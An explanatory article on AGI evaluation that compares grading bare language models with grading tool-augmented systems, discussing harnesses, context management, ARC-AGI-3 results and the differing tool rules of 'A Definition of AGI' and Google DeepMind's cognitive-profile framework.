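# Grading bare models versus tool-augmented AI systems in AGI assessments

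## What separates a bare model from a tool-augmented system?

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, when run with one set of software and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People use such scores to judge how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, so it matters whether a score describes the model alone or the model together with its software.

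A *bare model* is a trained model that a tester queries through a minimal interface, with no external tools and no memory carried between sessions. A *tool-augmented system* is a model together with the tools, memory and controlling software it runs with. An *external tool* is any program the model can call, such as web search or a code interpreter. The controlling software, called a *harness* or scaffold, feeds the model its inputs, carries out the actions the model requests, and keeps or discards the record of earlier steps. A scaffold leaves the model itself unchanged, according to the glossary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

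Some engineers distinguish "scaffolding" from "harness." Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs it. It also notes that many products use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. This broad sense suits assessment better, because changing either the scaffolding or the code changes the test conditions.

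### Weights and the context window

A harness does not change the model's weights, the numbers that make up a language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and took up 350 gigabytes. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After training, the weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version, whatever users type in the meantime.

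A model can nevertheless pick up new tasks while in use. Given three examples of an invented notation, it will often produce a correct fourth. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about how language models work, treats this as a central paradox because the parameters are frozen. The new information is in the text the model is processing. Software converts that text into *tokens*, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model then produces more tokens one at a time.

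The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one such call, input and output combined. The limit covers the instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, tool descriptions, and the model's own output, including its private reasoning. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. The company's current Claude models have room for a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Accuracy and recall decline as the text gets longer, so a fuller window isn't always better.

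A bare model can draw only on its weights and its context window. A chat looks continuous only because a program resends the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic's programming guide *Using the Messages API* therefore describes the interface as stateless by default. A programmer can even write some of the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own.

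A model therefore starts fresh when its context window is empty. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, say of agents on long projects that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's proposal for grading AI, adds that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window.

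Any memory that lasts longer than the context window has to come from outside the model. A *memory store* is a set of files or a database, separate from the weights, where the system saves information to read later. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means looking up relevant documents and placing them in the context window before the model answers. Either way, the information reaches the model as text in the context window, just as the user's question does. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes current models that write their own search queries, pick tools and choose what to retain. They still need other software to run the search and save the file.

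### One agent loop, step by step

An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop, with the result of each action feeding into the next. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a useful example because one of its engineers has published details of how it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

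The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools (one each for running commands on the computer, keeping a plan, and searching the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The user's sentence comes last. The whole prompt is the model's observation, and the user typed only a small part of it.

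The model then produces some private reasoning, followed by a request in a fixed format to run the command that prints the README file. The request is only text, and nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness runs the command, adds the reasoning, the request and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. With the file now in its window, the model can produce the next step, perhaps an edit, which the harness also carries out. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request, and the harness then hands control back. If the user complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, the harness sends the entire history again with the complaint at the end.

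The model chooses each action. The harness defines the available actions, determines which are permitted, executes the model's choices, formats the results, and sets any limit on the number of steps.

The harness also has to keep the prompt from outgrowing the context window, since a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Two techniques for handling a long history come up repeatedly in disputes over scores. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier steps available at later ones; without it, the model sees its past actions but not the reasoning behind them. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary so that work can continue within the window. A cruder alternative is to drop the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official harness at the time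 discarded the reasoning after every move and cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model was working out the game afresh on each turn.

### From a single question to a purpose-built harness

The simplest common test gives a model one question and no tools. For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the older tests in the series, the nonprofit ARC Prize sends the model a puzzle and grades the grid of coloured squares it returns. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default and lists any exceptions in its published settings. It also rules out web search, partly because a search query could leak the unpublished puzzles onto the internet.

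ARC-AGI-3 needs a loop around the model because the player has to act, see what changed and act again. The program in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* reads one action from each reply, retries when a structured reply is invalid, and records the run. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and treats every company's model alike. The model can carry forward notes it chooses, but it can't use the memory features its maker designed for it.

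ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, gives the model more support by turning on the provider's context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. Finished products such as ChatGPT and Codex also include tools and standing instructions. OpenAI argues for testing with the settings it uses in those products because, it says, they best match real-world use.

General-purpose agents have a broader scope, using files, commands and the web for almost any kind of work. Codex also belongs in this group, as does Anthropic's Claude Code. Both are closely tied to their makers' models, but Hugging Face notes that others, such as Hermes Agent, accept any model. This lets a tester keep the harness fixed and change the model, or keep the model fixed and change the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent test measures the harness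 and the model working together.

The *task-specific harness* is the furthest from a bare model, and its designers knew which test it would face. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize listed such systems separately from commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 led the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 with 37.6%, while the leading custom-built system ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the credit for that system's result belongs to the people who wrote the harness, who could study the public puzzles as they worked.

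ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of the partners that tested ARC-AGI-3 for weaknesses early on. PRO-LONG includes a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote new tools for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added separate programs for combat and for moving guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

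### Why "bare" is a matter of degree

Even asking a model a single question involves choices about how to run it. One example in Anthropic's guide is a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The request includes a length limit and an instruction to answer with only the letter. It doesn't mention reasoning, but Claude Opus 5.5 reasons before it answers because reasoning is on by default, and it uses 32 tokens to give one letter. A tester who switched reasoning off would be testing the same weights under a different condition.

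The reasoning effort setting can change a score a great deal. Within the Standard harness alone, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. More effort didn't always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", twice its result at "low".

Rules about memory are easier to miss because they are default settings. Anthropic's interface keeps a model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for Claude Haiku 5.5 but removes it for Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone who ran identical code on both would be comparing them under different memory rules, quite possibly without knowing it.

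The right harness also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers built resets into the harness. Such a fix can stay in a harness after models no longer need it.

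The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "inference-time enhancements" for techniques that improve a finished system without changing the underlying model. Every test includes some of them. A report that a model had "no tools" still leaves out the prompt, the reasoning setting and the rule for what the model keeps from one step to the next, and a reader needs all three to know how bare the model was.

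### What an AGI scorecard adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether a player can explore an unfamiliar game, work out the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove a system is AGI.

An *AGI scorecard* grades an AI system on many abilities against a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides that person's abilities into ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, and vision, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for each area are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The framework is a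 set of task specifications, not a dataset. Anyone can give the tasks to a system by hand, supplemented by whatever good tests exist at the time.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, though not the same ten, and they don't propose a total score. They would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then show where the system falls among those adults on each ability. They call the result a *cognitive profile*.

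Tools complicate a scorecard more than a benchmark. A calculator is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether a system can solve arithmetic problems, but correct answers from a calculator are weak evidence of the mathematical ability that a scorecard is supposed to rate. The two frameworks differ on this. Hendrycks and colleagues switch external tools off, while Burnell and colleagues want testers to grade the whole system, including its built-in tools.

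The underlying question in that disagreement is whether a score should measure a capacity of the trained model or the performance of the system people actually use. How much the choice matters in practice depends on how much tool rules change scores, and the 37-point gap between Astra's two results comes from a single test. The choice also matters for risk, because governments and companies look to capability scores for warning of serious harm and need to know whether to look for it in the model alone or in the system that somebody builds around it.

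## Why does "A Definition of AGI" switch external tools off?

Hendrycks and colleagues published "A Definition of AGI" in October 2025 because people were arguing about how far off AGI was without agreeing on what the term meant. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth), so a system that excels at only a few things does not qualify. To compare a system with that adult, they needed a list of an adult's mental abilities, and they took one from intelligence testing. The tool bans follow from that choice, because intelligence tests are designed to find out which abilities a person has, and outside help would distort the result.

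### Ten abilities and their scores

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The evidence for the theory comes from *factor analysis*, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Psychologists treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability. More than a century of this work has produced a hierarchy in which general intelligence divides into broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, and those divide into narrow ones, such as induction. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory's outline, at least implicitly. The theory has critics within psychology, and "A Definition of AGI" refers readers to them.

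Because the framework borrows a list of abilities that psychologists had already settled, nobody can declare success by narrowing the list to whatever a new system does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, credits the framework with this advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues drew their ten domains from the theory's broad abilities. They weighted the domains equally because they didn't know which abilities matter most in a machine. People's scores on reasoning tests predict their performance on other mental tests, but the researchers doubt that the same correlation has to hold for AI.

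Testers award points in small blocks for meeting a set standard. For example, the top mark on the American Advanced Placement exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology earns the full 2% for science. For induction, "A Definition of AGI" uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. A system earns 2% if it scores at or above the 90th percentile of people, 1% if it scores between the 50th and the 90th, and nothing if it scores lower. Testers give the puzzles once as pictures and once in words, for up to 4% in all.

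Here are the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 by domain, with the tool rules, which the authors stated for only some of the tasks:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Stated tool rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Off for commonsense; search on for current affairs |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Off for arithmetic |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | None |
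| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Off for text tasks |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Off throughout |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Off for hallucinations |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | None |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | None |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | None |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Some accounts give GPT-5 a total of 58%. The paper's summary has that figure, with 5% for working memory, but the paper's breakdown of working memory adds up to 4%. That makes the total 57%, which is also the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give on the framework's website.

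### What each ban protects

Arithmetic is the simplest case. A model that called a calculator would get the easier tasks, such as 2,405 times 61, right whether or not it could multiply. A calculator helps less with the harder tasks, which are school word problems such as finding the total when someone buys several bags of pens, because the solver must still decide what to multiply. With tools off, a right answer is evidence that the model can both choose the calculation and carry it out. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, is enough for the full 2%, provided the tester has checked that the model did not memorise them.

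"A Definition of AGI" sets no tool rule for algebra, geometry, probability or calculus, though a code interpreter could help with all four. Two testers could therefore follow the same instructions and report different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some variation of this kind and leave readers to judge whether a tester's grading is reasonable.

Textual working memory means holding a short list in mind and changing it. One task is to put a few words, most of them invented, in alphabetical order, and another is to add a number to a list and then reverse it. A model with a code interpreter could do either with a single line of code, so the task would test whether it could write that line. A similar worry applies to commonsense questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking a loaf. Someone who has to search for the answer lacks the knowledge the question is meant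 to test.

The ban on search matters more for hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. One of the paper's questions is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. To earn the 4% for this ability, a system without tools must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of highly specific factual questions. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%, and Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a defence of the framework by one of its authors and an editorial colleague.

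Search could hide the difference between a model that makes up answers and one that admits ignorance, since both may find the right page. The difference reappears when search turns up nothing useful. Testers therefore have good reason to turn search off when checking whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge.

The ban on external tools covers a domain's full 10% of the AGI score only in long-term memory storage. The tester presents material such as a short story or a phone number, then asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. The original text is no longer in the context window, and without tools the system can't look up saved notes. The material could only be stored in the weights, which don't change during use, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both bound to score zero.

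"A Definition of AGI" does allow search for current affairs, presumably because a model can't work out recent events by reasoning. GPT-5's training data stops at September 30, 2024, according to OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5*. Adults know the news because they keep learning, and search makes up for GPT-5's inability to do so, the same gap that its zero for storage reflects. Current affairs is worth only 1% of the score, but the exception shows that the paper's rules on tools vary by ability, with no general rule against information from outside the weights.

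### The capability contortion argument

"A Definition of AGI" bans external tools because workarounds can make a system appear to have abilities it lacks. AI systems are strong in some abilities and very weak in others, and developers and users compensate for the weak ones by relying on the strong ones. The system then succeeds at tasks for which a person would need the missing ability. The workaround breaks down sooner than the real ability would, so the system later fails on tasks that nobody tested. People who mistake workarounds for abilities will therefore misjudge when AGI will arrive. The remedy is to test each ability without its usual substitute.

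Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds *capability contortions* and give two examples. The first is using a long context window in place of long-term storage. Programmers put a whole codebase into the window so that the model appears to remember the project. The authors object that this is expensive, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

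In the second case, the model uses search in place of recall, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. "A Definition of AGI" argues that this hides two separate faults. The model can't reliably recall what its weights already hold, and it has no lasting memory of its own experience that it can update. Looking up a fact in a database helps with the first fault but does little for the second.

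The blog post *Continual Learning* supports the argument with the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticises other parts of the framework but agrees that models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence."

"A Definition of AGI" argues from how the systems work and reports no experiment comparing a workaround with the real ability over weeks. Whether the workaround eventually fails is an empirical question, and the answer can change. GPT-5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens, while current Claude models have one of a million, and compaction lets work continue past the limit. The case against long contexts was stronger in 2025 than it is now, although a longer window still doesn't give a model memory of earlier sessions.

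"A Definition of AGI" suggests that a proper memory could be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. (A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train while the original ones stay fixed.) Such a module would be an addition to the model, just as a database is. But in the paper's view, the module would let the system learn from experience, whereas a database only returns text.

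Hendrycks and colleagues explain why one weak ability matters so much by comparing overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which the worst component limits however well the others run. In this analogy, a contortion hides a broken part from the tester. The analogy doesn't fit well with the scoring, though, because the paper adds the ten domain scores together, so a strong domain makes up for a weak one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this its main objection. Multiplying the ten scores instead would bring GPT-5's total to zero, because it scored zero for storage.

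Reynolds asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend that testers report the cognitive profile as well as the total score.

"A Definition of AGI" also limits its total score to human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and says the score does not directly predict automation. The paper compares the AI with one educated adult, not with the pooled expertise of all educated adults, and leaves out physical skills. Systems that could cause particular kinds of harm are defined separately and might arrive before AGI. These limits make the ban on tools easier to defend. An employer who wanted the accounts done would let the AI use a spreadsheet,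 so a test of economic value that removed it would make little sense. The paper is assessing which abilities the AI itself has, and a spreadsheet would make those harder to measure.

### Could an AGI fail without its tools?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% signifies AGI. They might mean only that any system scoring 100% is an AGI, or also that every AGI would score 100%. If they mean only the first, banning external tools does no harm, because it just makes the test harder to pass, but if they also mean the second, the ban could exclude systems that should count as AGI.

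An AI could consist of four components, each unintelligent on its own, that together talk, plan and remember as well as an educated adult. If a tester disconnects the component that stores memories and then tests the other three on memory, those three will score zero, but that score doesn't measure how the system normally performs. Before disconnecting the component, the tester needs a reason to call it a tool and the others parts of the mind. Inefficiency can't be the reason, because training a language model is also very inefficient, and people don't discount the abilities it produces.

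The best argument for switching external tools off is that it helps restore the conditions under which psychologists learned to interpret these tests. A person who recalls a story two days later without notes must have remembered it, but a machine could also have looked it up or still had it in its context window. "A Definition of AGI" advises rephrasing questions for the same reason, since a model may have seen the test during training.

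The reply also deals with part of the four-component example. The ban applies only to *external* tools, and "A Definition of AGI" would evidently allow an added module that learned from experience, so a tester could examine the four components together. But the paper gives only examples of what counts as external, with no rule for deciding new cases.

One way to decide whether a component is a contortion is to ask what else a tester can expect of a system that passes with it attached. A person who can do arithmetic will also notice when a restaurant bill looks wrong, but a calculator helps only someone who already suspects the bill. If a memory component let a system apply a user's preferences unprompted and carry a procedure from one week to the next, passing would predict roughly the same other abilities as it does in a person, and it would be hard to keep calling the component a contortion.

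Banning external tools helps testers find out which abilities a model lacks, because tests are short. A critic could argue that if workarounds are brittle, a demanding enough test will expose them without a ban. But an exam that covers a week's worth of experience can't reveal a failure that appears after six months, so a tester who already knows the likely substitute has some reason to remove it in advance. This is a much weaker reason to deny that a complete system is an AGI.

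### GPT-5 did not take the test alone

"A Definition of AGI" tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning for each question. Reasoning before answering looks rather like a contortion, because the model uses its skill at writing to work through logic that it would often get wrong in a single step. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7%. Khoja and Hiscott describe this as a change from a model that struggled with simple puzzles to "reasoning models" that approach human fluency.

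Allowing long reasoning while excluding tools is defensible because the model produces all of the reasoning itself, and people also work through hard problems in steps. The comparison with people is weaker for working memory. A person who is read a list of digits has to recall it without seeing it, whereas the model has the list in its context window throughout and can copy it out while reasoning. "A Definition of AGI" treats the context window as the model's working memory, so it is at least consistent. It penalises long reasoning only in the speed domain, where thinking time counts against the limit.

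*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition also doesn't settle whether success after prompting is enough. A tester could follow every tool rule and still raise a score with carefully written prompts.

The image tasks are harder to reconcile with the ban on external tools. The framework gives 1% each for generating simple images, complicated images and short videos, and GPT-5 received 2% of the possible 3%. The tasks include a horse with eight legs and a labelled diagram of an elephant. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to put a complicated mental picture on paper, while an AI computes the image directly. They keep the tasks anyway, as a proxy for the ability to turn an abstract idea into something visible.

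GPT-5 can't have made those images. OpenAI's reference page for the model lists images as input only, and *GPT-5 Chat* gives the same limit for a version that ChatGPT used. OpenAI has separate models for producing images, such as the one described in *GPT Image 1*. Language models can call these models through a tool. For example, OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* lists a newer image model as an option for the company's "image generation tool."

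The lack of audio support affects the score more. GPT-5 earned 4% for transcribing speech and 2% for speaking naturally, and other models must have supplied those abilities too. Together with the 2% for visual generation, these account for 8 of GPT-5's 57 points. Without them, GPT-5 scores 49%, and its gain over GPT-4, which received nothing for sight or sound, falls from 30 points to 22. Khoja and Hiscott list image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements.

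"A Definition of AGI" counts the whole ChatGPT product when it scores GPT-5 on images and speech, but only the language model when it scores memory and recall. A defender could say that ChatGPT is one product built entirely by OpenAI, much as a brain has regions that specialise in vision or speech. But OpenAI could equally build in a memory store or a search engine, and the paper would switch those off. To be consistent, it would have to count either the whole product or the language model alone for every ability.

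In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on general intelligence, applies a stricter standard to a newer system, GPT-6 Astra. It warns against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems had shown between them. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived with Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither named a definition. Within days OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had produced it, and the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. By AGI Society's standard, GPT-5 would lose its points for images and speech.

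### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's comparison of Astra with earlier proposals for testing general intelligence also found that nobody had directly tested the model on some dimensions. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore out of date as a description of the best systems. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues link to ARC-AGI-3, but Astra has since nearly solved that test with its provider's context management turned on.

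Khoja has given a forecast instead of a new score, with a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added, in a note on his article with Hiscott, that newer models make him more confident in those dates.

The forecast depends heavily on the rule against tools. A system with full marks everywhere else and nothing for storage would score 90%, so a score above 95% requires more than half of the storage points, earned in a new session with tools off. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every other gap, but they say storage needs a breakthrough. They are in effect predicting when models will start to learn after training. Someone who counted an external memory store as memory would have reason to expect the same score sooner.

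## Why does Google DeepMind want the whole system graded?

Hendrycks and colleagues switch search off because it can hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues, in the framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, count a search engine as part of the AI if it comes built into the product. Both groups borrow from psychology and want to compare AI with the mental abilities of educated adults, but they disagree about what counts as part of the AI.

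### Ten faculties and a profile

Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic eight. The researchers hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They say experiments still have to show how each faculty relates to performance outside the test.

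To grade a faculty, testers would use many tasks that each isolate one ability. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen the answers in training, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. Formats should vary too, because a quirk in one format can distort a score. For the cognitive profile, testers then calculate the percentage of a large human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

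A profile should also show how uncertain each score is. One cause of uncertainty is that an AI system can give very different answers when a tester repeats a task. A later Google DeepMind benchmark gives an idea of the size of this effect. Kelly (2026), who also worked on the framework, announced the benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam*. It tests reliability with 544 simple, everyday questions in groups of four similar items. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 85.6% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to solve all four items in a group across repeated attempts.

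### Judging results and ignoring mechanisms

The framework grades what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. This preference goes back to Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed five grades, from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A "Competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. In September 2023 they graded chatbots such as ChatGPT "Emerging". Three of the researchers, including Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, also worked on the 2026 framework.

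One of Google DeepMind's six principles for defining AGI is that the definition should concern "capabilities, not processes". Its researchers arrived at this by considering the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. They reasoned that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it can think, and more useful for judging its effects.

The principle removes one reason for banning tools. If only the result counts, a system that finds a date by searching has done as well as one that recalled it. But Morris and colleagues limit the principle. Their chart grades Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small tasks online, as "No AI". Customers can get a wide range of mental work out of it, but people do that work. Someone still has to decide when a component's contribution stops being the AI's own.

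### Can a tester take the system apart?

Burnell and colleagues give three reasons for grading the whole system. One is that they expect isolating the core model to become less and less practical, because developers often don't disclose how a new system works inside and its components may be hard to separate.

Whether this is true depends on the component. Search is easy to separate from the model. A programmer with direct access to a model chooses which tools to offer it, and ARC Prize already runs its older puzzle tests without search. Google DeepMind has restricted access too. Rojas reports that the tests in Humanity's First Exam run in evaluation containers, which are closed software environments with no internet connection.

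Other components are harder to remove. A tester who uses ChatGPT itself can't remove the standing instructions OpenAI has written for it. The tester could connect to the underlying model instead, but would then not be grading the product. If a company sold only the finished product, outsiders could grade only the whole system.

A component can also be hard to separate from a model even if it is easy to switch off, because the model may have been trained to rely on it. Suppose a company trained a model to look up facts instead of memorizing them. Turning off search might take one line of code, but nobody intended the model to be used that way, and its low score would partly reflect the company's choice to leave facts to search. The practical argument for grading the whole system gets stronger the more closely developers train models and tools together.

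Secrecy is a less convincing reason, because it also makes whole-system grading harder. If a company does not say which tools its product uses, a tester who sees the score rise can't tell whether the model improved or the company added a tool. The tester also can't give people the same tools as the AI, which Burnell and colleagues require.

### What a model-only score leaves out

Google DeepMind also argues that a model-only result doesn't show how the system performs when people use it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support this, since a reader who saw only the lower one would badly underestimate what the model does with its maker's context management. Some tests are impossible without a harness. For example, OSWorld 2.0 tests operating a computer, and a bare model can't click on anything. AGI Society lists Astra's result on that test as 72.6%. The 2026 framework also includes tool use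 as an ability under the faculty of generation, so a test without tools would leave part of the profile blank.

But one model is usually deployed in many forms. The same OpenAI model may run in ChatGPT, in Codex and in other companies' harnesses, with different tools and instructions in each. A reader who sees a profile of one product learns little about the others. Separate profiles suit a business choosing a product, but a government official who wants to know how far AI has come would have to compare several profiles of the same model.

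Burnell and colleagues also weaken the argument by writing that cognitive tests don't replace end-to-end evaluations, in which testers try a system on the actual work it will do. End-to-end evaluations can inform release decisions and predict economic effects, while cognitive tests can explain why a system fails and help developers improve it.

Explaining a failure usually requires looking at the components separately. If a system gets a history question wrong, the model may have lacked the knowledge, it may have failed to search, or the search may have returned a bad page. A single score for the whole system doesn't distinguish between these. The framework advises test designers to isolate each faculty, partly to "precisely diagnose model weaknesses", which is hard when other components compensate for those weaknesses.

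So deployed performance is a very good reason to evaluate whole systems end to end, but a weaker reason to build cognitive profiles of whole systems. It still matters for profiles, because they are also supposed to show how a system compares with people. If a product reliably remembers its users through a built-in component, a profile that ignored that component would be wrong about the product.

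### The comparison with the brain

Burnell and colleagues also point out that the human brain is modular, with different but connected systems for different functions. We don't discount a person's eyesight just because one region of the brain handles it.

The fact that brains have modules is a good answer to anyone who says that an assembly of components can't count as one intelligence, but it doesn't help a tester decide which components to include. The regions of a brain develop together, go wherever the person goes and serve nobody else. A web search engine serves millions of people and several competing AI models. A memory module that a company trained together with its model would be much more like a brain region. Philosophers disagree about whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, and the existence of brain modules doesn't settle that question.

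Psychologists also learned much of what they know about these modules by studying them separately. Burnell and colleagues cite studies of patients showing that the ability to learn skills can be separate from the ability to learn facts. The brain comparison is therefore a reason to test components separately as well as together.

The researchers conclude that testers should evaluate the system as a whole, "including any built-in tools or modules", but they don't define "built-in". Codex comes with tools for running commands and searching the web, so presumably those would count and a database that a customer connects later would not. On that reading, a company could improve its product's profile by including a search engine that most customers were already adding themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly don't define "external".

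### The person with a calculator

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that the intelligence they would attribute to a model depends on the harness around it. They compare this to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator or a computer. Two teams could put the same model in different harnesses and publish different profiles without either making a mistake, so readers would need to know the harness as well as the model.

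They also accept that tools can obscure what a test measures. Psychologists usually restrict outside aids to target one mental process. For example, a tester might ask about historical events to measure semantic memory, which is memory for general facts. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead.

Burnell and colleagues offer no general solution to these "thorny issues" and say that test designers must consider them for each cognitive test. This puts them closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than the phrase "whole-system grading" suggests, since a tester could follow the 2026 framework and still turn search off for a history quiz. But Hendrycks and colleagues name particular tests on which tools must be off, whereas Burnell and colleagues leave the choice to the test designer. Two careful testers could therefore choose differently and produce profiles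 that aren't comparable.

Their example also fits poorly with their neutrality about mechanisms. For memory, they want to grade how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it is implemented. A tester who doesn't mind where a system keeps its facts needs a reason to object when the facts are on the internet. The most natural reason is that the system didn't store them but only found them on pages other people wrote. That objection doesn't apply to notes the system wrote itself.

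### The same tools for people

Whatever tools a test designer allows, Burnell and colleagues insist that the people in the human sample work under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to external tools.

An invented example, a history quiz with 100 questions, shows what this rule does. Without search, the median person gets 40 and the system gets 80. With search on both sides, the person gets 92 and the system 95. Search raises the system's score by 15 points but cuts its lead from 40 points to 3, because search helps most where knowledge is missing. The rule forbids comparing a system that can search with a person who can't, which would make the lead 55 points.

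The equal-conditions rule allows both of the other comparisons, and both are fair, but only the one without search measures memory. To grade memory, a tester still has to disconnect part of the "whole" system, and the rule doesn't specify when to do that.

If everyone taking an arithmetic test has a calculator, nearly everyone will find that 347 × 86 is 29,842, and the question won't show who is good at arithmetic. If nobody has one, the question does test arithmetic, but the conditions are still unequal, because a model that reasons before it answers can write down 27,760 and 2,082 and then add them, while a person without paper has to remember both numbers. Giving people pencil and paper would be fairer, even though the model doesn't use them.

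The framework already allows this sort of rough equivalence for reading. Language models receive text as tokens rather than recognising letters on a page, so Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

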